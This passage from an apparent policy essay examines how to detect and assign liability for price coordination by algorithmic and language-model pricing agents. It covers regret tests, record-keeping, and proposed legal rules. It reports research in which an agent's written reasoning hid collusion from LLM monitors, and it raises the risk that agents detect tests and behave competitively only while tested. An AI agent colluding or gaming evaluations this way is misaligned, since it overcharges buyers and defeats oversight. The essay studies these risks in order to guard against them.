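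Failing the test shows that the firm could have earned more, given what its rivals actually charged. That can happen without coordination. The GPT agents in Lee's experiment, whose prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that they lost their customers, would have very high regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang see this as a minor problem because a profit-seeking firm has little reason to use a program that prices badly. That is a fair defence of the test as a rule for pricing software, but not as proof of coordination.

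### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that is hard for almost all of these tests. One seller uses a learning program that keeps its regret low. The other draws its price every day from the same probability distribution and never reacts to anything. Neither seller makes a threat, yet prices stay high.

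The two-firm market shows how this works. Suppose the fixed seller charges 20 on about 37% of days and something between 13.68 and 20 on the others, such that its chance of charging more than any price p in that range is

3.68/(p − 10)

The learner sells 100 units whenever it is cheaper than the fixed seller, so its average profit at price p is 100(p − 10) × 3.68/(p − 10), or 368 a day, at any price in the range. If the fixed seller charges 20 slightly more often, the learner does best just below 20 and learns to stay there. The fixed seller then undercuts it on the 63% of days when it doesn't charge 20, and also earns about 368 a day on average. Buyers pay an average of 17.36.

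Less carefully chosen probabilities can also keep prices high. If the fixed seller picked any price between 10 and 20 at random, the learner would settle at about 15 and buyers would pay 13.75 on average, well above the competitive price of 10.

The learner stays near 20 because the fixed seller often charges high prices, so the learner can charge a high price and still win often enough to make it worthwhile. The fixed seller can't threaten anyone, because its prices don't depend on what the learner does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the arrangement can still be stable, meaning that neither seller can gain much by switching to any other program.

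| Test | Agents that punish cuts | Agents that never try undercutting | Fixed seller and learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen for steady or matching prices | Often catches them | Often catches them | Probably misses them |
| Before-and-after study | Can detect the price rise | Can detect the price rise | Can detect the price rise |
| Reading the code | Only if someone wrote the rule | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
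| Forced price cut | Usually catches them | Finds no punishment | Finds no punishment |
| Regret test | Both fail | Both fail | Only the fixed seller fails |

Code inspection and the forced price cut therefore fail in this case, because what they test for is absent. A screen based on margins might still detect the high prices if the investigator knew the sellers' costs.

The learner passes the regret test, because it is doing as well as it can against the fixed seller's prices. But the fixed seller could have earned nearly 1,000 a day by always charging slightly less than the learner, so its regret is more than 600 a day. Hartline, Wang and Zhang answer that their audit would therefore catch the fixed seller, and that two sellers can't both have low calibrated regret while their prices stay high. The regret test still answers the objection, provided the authority audits every seller in the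 market, because an audit of the learner alone would find nothing wrong.

It is less clear what the fixed seller has done. If it had undercut the learner every day, the learner would have cut its price too and the profit would have vanished, so random prices were a sensible choice. This is also not obviously tacit coordination, since only one of the sellers responds to the other. To find liability, a court would have to condemn a firm for charging random prices and ignoring its competitor. Records of how the firm chose its probabilities would be better evidence. If it had studied the learner's program and picked prices that would keep the learner near 20, that would look a lot like what Amazon allegedly did with Project Nessie.

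There is no evidence yet of how often this happens outside theory. The model has two sellers and assumes that buyers purchase the same total amount at any price up to the maximum. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that if both sellers use certain common learning programs in a market where the cheaper seller takes every buyer, prices fall to the competitive level. Still, the model shows that a law against programs that threaten or punish would not guarantee competitive prices.

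### Records an investigator needs

Most of these tests are impossible if the firms have kept only their prices. For language-model agents, four kinds of record matter most.

- Model version. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently in the same market, so testing this year's model is poor evidence of what last year's would have done. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, nobody can rerun it. For a program that keeps learning, the investigator needs a saved copy from the period in question.
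- Prompts. Small changes in wording can move prices. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompts of 19 trained models, 12 of them charged that price instead of the one they had learned. The record should include any notes the agent wrote to itself, because it read them before setting the next price.
- Logs. The investigator needs everything the agent saw at each decision, along with its price and sales. A regret test also needs the probability of each price and the cost that the firm entered into the program, because a cost recorded at the time is harder to dispute later.
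- Random seeds. These are the starting numbers for a model's random choices, and they let an investigator repeat a run. When Tran and Yu copied a market and changed nothing, the two versions gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls on their own servers, but in only 23% to 45% of calls through OpenAI's paid service, which doesn't guarantee that a seed will reproduce an answer. An investigator who relies on such a service will need many more runs to separate the effect of a price cut from chance.

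Both firms have to keep these records for the same period. One firm's complete files show how its own agent behaved, but a test that forces a price cut also requires the other firm's agent.

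## Choosing a liability rule that does not depend on intent

Good records would let a court see how two pricing agents behave, but that behaviour has legal consequences only if some rule covers it. Several scholars have proposed rules that could make a firm liable for coordination nobody planned, though most would need new legislation.

| Rule | What the claimant proves | What the firm may answer | Main evidence | Likeliest error |
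|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a design property | The program rewards and punishes rivals | The program lacks that property | Code, invented inputs, forced price cuts | Missing programs that keep prices high without punishing |
| Duty of care | The firm carelessly let a program follow rivals' prices | It took reasonable precautions | Code, and tests of whether the program looks for profitable cuts | Missing programs that look for cuts but find none that pay |
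| Reasonableness or strict liability | The agent caused a harm that the law recognises | Its care was reasonable (no defence under strict liability) | Forced price cuts, before-and-after studies | Treating an ordinary high price as a harm |
| Rebuttable presumption | The firm or its market fails a first test | Its records and agent show independent pricing | A screen or regret test, then tests of the agent | Condemning innocent firms with poor records |
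| Certification | The firm used an agent without a valid certificate | The certificate was valid | Tests before use | Certifying an agent that later behaves differently |

### A ban on rewarding and punishing rivals

Harrington proposes a per se ban on pricing programs that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. A claimant would have to prove what the program does, but not that anyone intended it. The firm could dispute the test, but it could not argue that the program also saved money. Harrington is also open to a milder version, in which the FTC would weigh a program's benefits against its tendency to raise prices.

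In the two-firm example, an investigator could give copies of an agent two invented histories and compare the prices it sets.

| Type of agent | Price when the rival has been charging 20 | Price when the rival has just cut to 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only today's profit | 19.99 | 17.99 |
| Rewards and punishes | 20 | 10 |
| Copies the rival | 20 | 18 |
| Never tries undercutting | 20 | 20 |

As in the forced-cut test, following the rival's price down is weak evidence by itself. The agent's price while the rival charges 20 is more informative, because a competing agent would charge 19.99 and take the whole market, while an agent that rewards its rival would stay at 20.

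Harrington's ban would cover the agent that drops to 10. It might also cover the copying program, which responds to high prices with high ones and to low prices with low ones. It would not cover an agent that never tries undercutting.

To decide how widely to draw the ban, Harrington suggests looking at a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of collusive programs that the ban catches / share of competitive programs that it catches

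Suppose a narrow ban on starting price wars catches 40% of collusive programs and 1% of competitive ones, a ratio of 40 to 1. Extending the ban to programs that copy prices might raise those shares to 90% and 15%, a ratio of 6 to 1. The narrow ban harms fewer innocent firms but misses most collusive programs, so Harrington would not simply choose the definition with the highest ratio.

Harrington is fairly optimistic that a good definition exists. A program can estimate demand, respond to costs and offer personalized prices without trying to influence its rivals. Some of these features make coordination harder. For example, experimenting with prices disturbs a common price, and rivals can't easily monitor personalized prices.

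Harrington proposes that researchers find the definition by running learning programs in many simulated markets and looking for properties that appear only when prices are high. They would then forbid those properties and run the programs again. The rerun is important because the programs studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso seemed to keep prices high by never trying the deviations that would have been profitable. A ban on punishing deviations might have no effect on such programs.

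A published definition would let managers test their own software. They would have to keep testing it, because a program that is still learning can develop a forbidden property after passing a test.

### A duty not to follow rivals blindly

Schwartz would regulate the program that copies prices instead of the program that takes advantage of it. In the Gullible Agent scenario, one of the two firms copies the other's price every minute. The leading firm sells about 50 units a day at any price up to 20, so it earns 100 a day at a price of 12, 250 at 15 and 500 at 20. Any program that tries different prices will learn to charge 20, because the copying firm matches each increase and the leader doesn't lose sales to a cheaper rival. Schwartz points out that the leader receives almost the same data as a monopolist would.

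Neither firm needs a bad motive. The leader's program searches for profitable prices, and the other firm may only have ticked a box on a marketplace's website. Amazon and Walmart offer sellers built-in tools that track a competitor's price between a floor and a ceiling. Schwartz cites research that found such pricing on roughly a third of Amazon's 1,600 best-selling products in 2015. Schwartz also cites simulations in which a learning program reached higher prices against a simple rule than against another learning program.

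Restraining the leader would be difficult. A court could keep it from seeing the copying firm's price, but the leader could still learn from its own sales that higher prices are more profitable. The leader also looks like an ordinary seller responding to the market, and a rule against raising prices would punish firms for finding out what customers will pay.

Schwartz therefore proposes that firms using pricing programs have a duty of care to make sure the programs are not unreasonably prone to follow prices above the competitive level. The closest analogy is to cybersecurity, where some proposals would hold a company liable for software that is too easy to hack. Congress would probably have to create the duty. The FTC would enforce it, and could act against the companies that supply the tools instead of suing thousands of small shops.

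Schwartz answers three objections.

- Small firms might give up useful software. Schwartz replies that marketplaces earn money from sales and can afford to build better tools. That is plausible for Amazon but less so for a small software supplier.
- More firms might buy from the same few suppliers, which could make coordination easier. Schwartz replies that many sellers already use their marketplace's tool and that avoiding pure copying is a low bar.
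- Courts might not be able to tell which programs are too gullible. Schwartz would begin with a narrow rule against programs that react to competitors but never check whether a lower price would earn more. Reading the code would usually settle this for a simple program, while a learned one would need experiments.

The narrow rule is predictable, but a program can obey it and still keep prices high. Suppose the copying firm tries a price of 19.80 for one hour a week. If the rival doesn't react, the firm earns about 41 in that hour instead of 21 and learns that undercutting is profitable. If the rival also copies prices within a minute, the firm earns about 20 and concludes that it should return to a price of 20. Two copying programs could both run this test and leave the price at 20.

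In the original example, both firms use agents that can do more than copy. An agent that has tried undercutting and learned that its rival retaliates would satisfy the duty, while one that never considers a lower price might not. The duty could therefore cover passive agents that Harrington's ban does not. Schwartz leaves open how to handle sophisticated agents that learn to coordinate, partly because in January 2026 they did not yet seem achievable. The experiments with language models make this open problem more serious.

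### Treating agents as risky

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the broader principle that people should not be able to lower their legal duties by replacing a human agent with a program. They argue that because programs lack intentions in the human sense, the law should judge their use by objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone was thinking.

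They propose two ways to do this. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, where a rule requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, it could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If a human would already face strict liability, the program's user would too.

Presuming intent would not make the two firms liable under the Sherman Act, because the missing element is an agreement. A price of 20 may be a foreseeable consequence of using the agents, but a seller can intend to charge 20 without agreeing to it with anyone. Gervais and Nay prefer to decide case by case whether an agent's conduct should count as intentional under a particular legal rule, but that would not establish an agreement either.

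A standard of reasonable care could make the firms liable, but only if the law first treated coordinated prices as a harm. Ayres and Balkin's examples are defamation and copyright, where the law already protects the victim. A human manager may lawfully watch a rival and charge 20. Even if using software should not reduce a firm's duties, it is not obvious why the firm should have a greater duty when software does the same thing as the manager. The best reason is probably that software makes coordination easier and a firm can test it in advance, but a legislature would have to accept that reasoning.

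If it did, a court could compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Buyers in the example overpay by 300,000 over 300 days. Suppose there was a 10% chance of this when the firms installed the agents, and a test costing 5,000 would have halved that chance. The test would have saved buyers 15,000 on average, so skipping it was unreasonable. Ayres and Balkin apply a similar comparison of risk and usefulness to defective products. They would also divide responsibility among the developer of a language model, the company that adapts it for pricing and the seller, giving each duties suited to its role.

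Strict liability would be simpler, because the firms would owe buyers the overcharge even if they had been careful. It would also remove the firms' incentive to avoid checking whether their agents were coordinating. But a court might mistake an ordinary high price for a coordinated one, and a careful firm would then have no defence.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual reason for looking at a person's actual state of mind is to protect human liberty, and that this reason doesn't apply to programs because they have no liberty to protect. For example, the US Supreme Court requires prosecutors in online threat cases to prove that the speaker understood the threatening nature of the words, partly so that people aren't afraid to speak. A program can't be frightened into silence. But the person who pays the damages or goes to prison is still human and may give up a useful program out of fear,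 so the argument is stronger when the penalty is a modest payment than when it is a criminal conviction.

### Making the firm explain

Firms hold most of the evidence about their agents, so a legislature could require them to explain suspicious behaviour. A claimant would first run a test that doesn't require the firm's code, such as a screen of market data. If the test was positive, the court would presume coordination unless the firm showed otherwise.

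Two existing proposals would shift the burden of proof, but neither covers two firms that use separate agents and share no data. A 2024 Senate bill that Schwartz discusses would have presumed an agreement between competitors that shared private data through a pricing algorithm. Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* describes a newer test by Harrington for agreements to adopt a third party's algorithm. If firms have such an agreement, the algorithm's prices should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should charge more on average than other firms.

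Riemer and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, would go much further, treating the use of a reasoning agent for market decisions as implying an intention to collude and making the firm prove that the agent does not undermine competition. The implied intention is hard to defend, because a firm can use such an agent without intending to collude. It would be clearer to presume that the agents coordinate, which a test can confirm or disprove.

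The court's presumption also determines how the firms can rebut it. If the court presumes an agreement, the firms can win by producing logs that show they never communicated. If it presumes coordination, they must produce their agents for testing. The full test requires both agents, so each firm should give a copy of its agent to a neutral expert, since exchanging pricing software directly would help the firms coordinate.

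The presumption could turn a weak screen into reasonably good evidence. The screen described earlier flagged 18 coordinated markets and 49 innocent ones. If further tests cleared 90% of the innocent markets and mistakenly cleared 10% of the coordinated ones, about 16 coordinated markets and five innocent ones would remain, so 77% of the findings would be right.

But suppose the firms in a fifth of the flagged markets no longer have the necessary records and are automatically held liable. The court would then find liability in about 17 coordinated markets and 14 innocent ones. A fair rule would specify in advance which records firms need to keep, and it would treat a small shop with missing logs differently from a large seller that deleted its logs after receiving a complaint.

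### Testing agents before firms use them

Riemer and colleagues would require AI reasoning agents to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions that affect markets. They tested a small DeepSeek model in a simulated two-firm market that other researchers have also used. When they told the agents to maximise profit, the average price was 1.67, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. When they also told the agents to avoid collusion, the average price rose to 1.90 and profits fell.

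The same kind of instruction worked better with GPT-5.4, so this failure probably has more to do with small models than with instructions in general. A more lasting result is that an agent's written reasoning can fail to reveal collusion. Riemer and colleagues altered the model's internal activity while it was reasoning, and could raise its profits from almost exactly the competitive level to 78% of the way to the monopoly level. Another model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and seven models acting as judges also failed to track the change reliably. A certificate should therefore depend on the prices an agent charges, not on how innocent its reasoning sounds.

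The proposed certificate would use private tests that change often, so that developers can't train for them. The tests would pit the agent against copies of itself, agents known to collude and agents known to compete. It would have to price sensibly near the competitive level, because an agent that loses money by charging extremely high prices doesn't help buyers. Changing the agent's instructions or retraining it would void the certificate.

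Riemer and colleagues consider several objections.

- Simulated markets are too simple. They reply that this would rule out almost any controlled experiment, and that real markets may make coordination easier because sellers meet repeatedly and demand is predictable. New sellers and changing costs could also make it harder, so the reply doesn't settle much.
- Humans may lawfully do the same thing. They reply that the law tolerates human coordination because it is difficult and unstable, and software changes that. This is a good reason to reconsider the law, though some human coordination has lasted for years.
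- Existing competition law can adapt. They reply that courts still look for intent or agreement, and that high prices alone can have innocent causes. The two-firm example supports them on both points.
- Better technology and market pressure will solve the problem. They reply that sellers have little reason to reject software that raises their profits. This is persuasive, although a new seller with a competitive agent could still undercut them where entry is easy.
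- Certification is premature and expensive. They reply that later enforcement may find no evidence to act on. But enforcers can still test agents afterwards if firms have to keep them, so this is a weaker reason to require approval in advance.

Cost is probably the most serious difficulty. With 100 approved agents, there are 5,050 possible pairs to test, counting each agent paired with itself, and 171,700 possible groups of three. An authority could test only a sample, and would have to retest whenever a supplier released a new version. If small sellers couldn't afford certificates, the rule might leave fewer competitors in the market.

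In the two-firm example, the authority could simulate the real market almost exactly. An agent that held the price at 20 against a copy of itself would fail. If both agents passed and later coordinated with each other, the certificates should protect the firms from damages for the period before they could have noticed, but not from an order to change the agents.

### Matching the proof to the sanction

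A test that is too weak to justify a prison sentence can still justify changing a program. A US civil claimant, unlike a prosecutor, usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. Civil antitrust liability also doesn't require mens rea, as Appel notes in *Economic Terminators* (2024). But the Sherman Act still requires an agreement, so imposing the sanctions below in the two-firm example would require a new rule.

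| Sanction | Proof that would justify it | Position of the two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | Agreement and intent beyond reasonable doubt | No one should go to prison |
| Damages | A breach of the new rule and an overcharge, both more likely than not | Possible if tests of the actual agents confirm coordination |
| Order to change the software | A substantial risk of coordination and a cheap, reversible remedy | Possible on weaker evidence |

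The screen's figures show why an order needs less proof than damages. Only 27% of its flags were right, which is far too few to justify damages. But by the earlier comparison of mistakes, an order that costs buyers 200 a day when it is unnecessary is justified if the chance of coordination is above one in six, so a flag from the screen would be enough. A flag alone would not be enough if an unnecessary order cost them 1,000 a day.

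US courts don't normally grant a final order on a 27% chance that the claimant is right, so a statute would have to permit it. The order should also expire unless later tests support it. Unlike a year in prison, a change to a firm's instructions can be undone, and the firm can do it within an hour.

According to *Slaying the Pricing Hydra* (Ogilvie-Thompson, 2026), a court could order that a program stop using or storing rivals' prices, change its own prices more slowly, or be tested in a simulated market. With compliance tests, the judge would not have to choose a price.

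Ogilvie-Thompson also cites a study that found lower petrol prices after Austria allowed stations to raise them only once a day. Such a rule leaves firms free to cut prices, unlike a ban on all frequent changes. In the two-firm example, it would slow the climb to 20 but would not make either agent leave that price. An order to use programs that keep calibrated regret low would address the price more directly, though it would need better data than a limit on price increases would.

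To recover damages, a claimant should also have to prove how much the coordination raised the price. Ogilvie-Thompson suggests that triple damages could make collusive strategies unprofitable. But if a court identifies less than a third of the overcharge, triple damages still leave the firms with some of their gains. It would still be fairer to start with ordinary damages for carelessness and reserve triple damages for firms that knew what their agents were doing.

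### Which rules work outside pricing

A ban on a design property could work well for spoofing. Investigators could rely on the simulated-market test for cancelled orders, without needing to know what the agent's owner intended. A reasonable-care rule could also make a firm liable if it skipped an obvious test and let its agent inflate a share price before selling to investors who followed the rise.

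These rules don't make two informed agents liable for holding back from buying, because traders have no duty to buy more. Lawmakers would first have to decide that holding back is wrongful, since changing the mental element doesn't make it so.

Schwartz's duty of care doesn't transfer easily to manipulation either. A shop that blindly copies high prices harms its customers, but an investor who blindly follows a rising share price is usually the victim, so making that investor liable would punish the wrong person.

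For shareholder groups, a presumption makes sense mainly for disclosure. Investigators could test it by replaying the market without the other funds' purchases to see whether an agent would still have bought. If not, that would show that its purchase depended on theirs, but not that the funds shared a purpose. A duty of reasonable care would be hard to define, because a manager can't promptly see who else is buying.

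Criminal conspiracy should keep its intent element. In most crimes, prosecutors can point to a harmful act as well as the defendant's state of mind, but a conspiracy can be complete before anyone does any harm. The conduct in the two-firm example is also lawful by itself. Without an intentional agreement, little would distinguish a conspirator from someone whose software reacted to another person's software.

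Ayres and Balkin list criminal law among the areas where intent requirements might shield users of AI. Applying their reasonableness standard directly to conspiracy could expose a manager who chose pricing software carelessly to the same charge as one who organised a cartel. The liberty argument they accept for humans is a good reason to avoid this.

Asil and Wollmann are still right to worry that people will delegate crimes to software. But a person who deliberately uses an agent to make a criminal deal already has a guilty purpose, and prosecutors can use wilful blindness against someone who deliberately avoids the evidence. A careless firm could face damages or a separate regulatory penalty without being labelled a conspirator. Appel raises the possibility of criminal liability without mens rea, but also sees the ethical problem and prefers prevention.

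### How firms might game the rules

A rule that depends on knowledge rewards firms for not checking their software, and Schwartz notes that it also gives a firm whose software is easily deceived little incentive to improve it. A duty to test and strict liability both remove ignorance as an excuse, but under strict liability firms might still avoid tests whose results a claimant could use against them. Lawmakers could require large sellers to keep their test results and reduce the penalty for firms that report a problem and fix it quickly.

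Some firms would try to pass the test while barely changing what buyers pay. Appel warns that an algorithm might price just below the level that attracts enforcers. If an authority investigated only prices above 15 in the two-firm example, the agents could settle at 14.99, and buyers would still overpay by 499 a day. A threshold that firms can't predict would make this harder, but honest firms would also find it harder to know whether they are complying.

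Agents might also detect a test and compete only while it lasts. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking a model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test, and altering that activity to counteract them. This could help when developers provide access to the model, but an authority would have to check that the alteration didn't itself change the agent's pricing.

Investigators could also replay real situations from the firm's logs. If an agent charged 20 on several hundred real days but the same version charged 10 when investigators replayed those days, the difference would justify a closer look.
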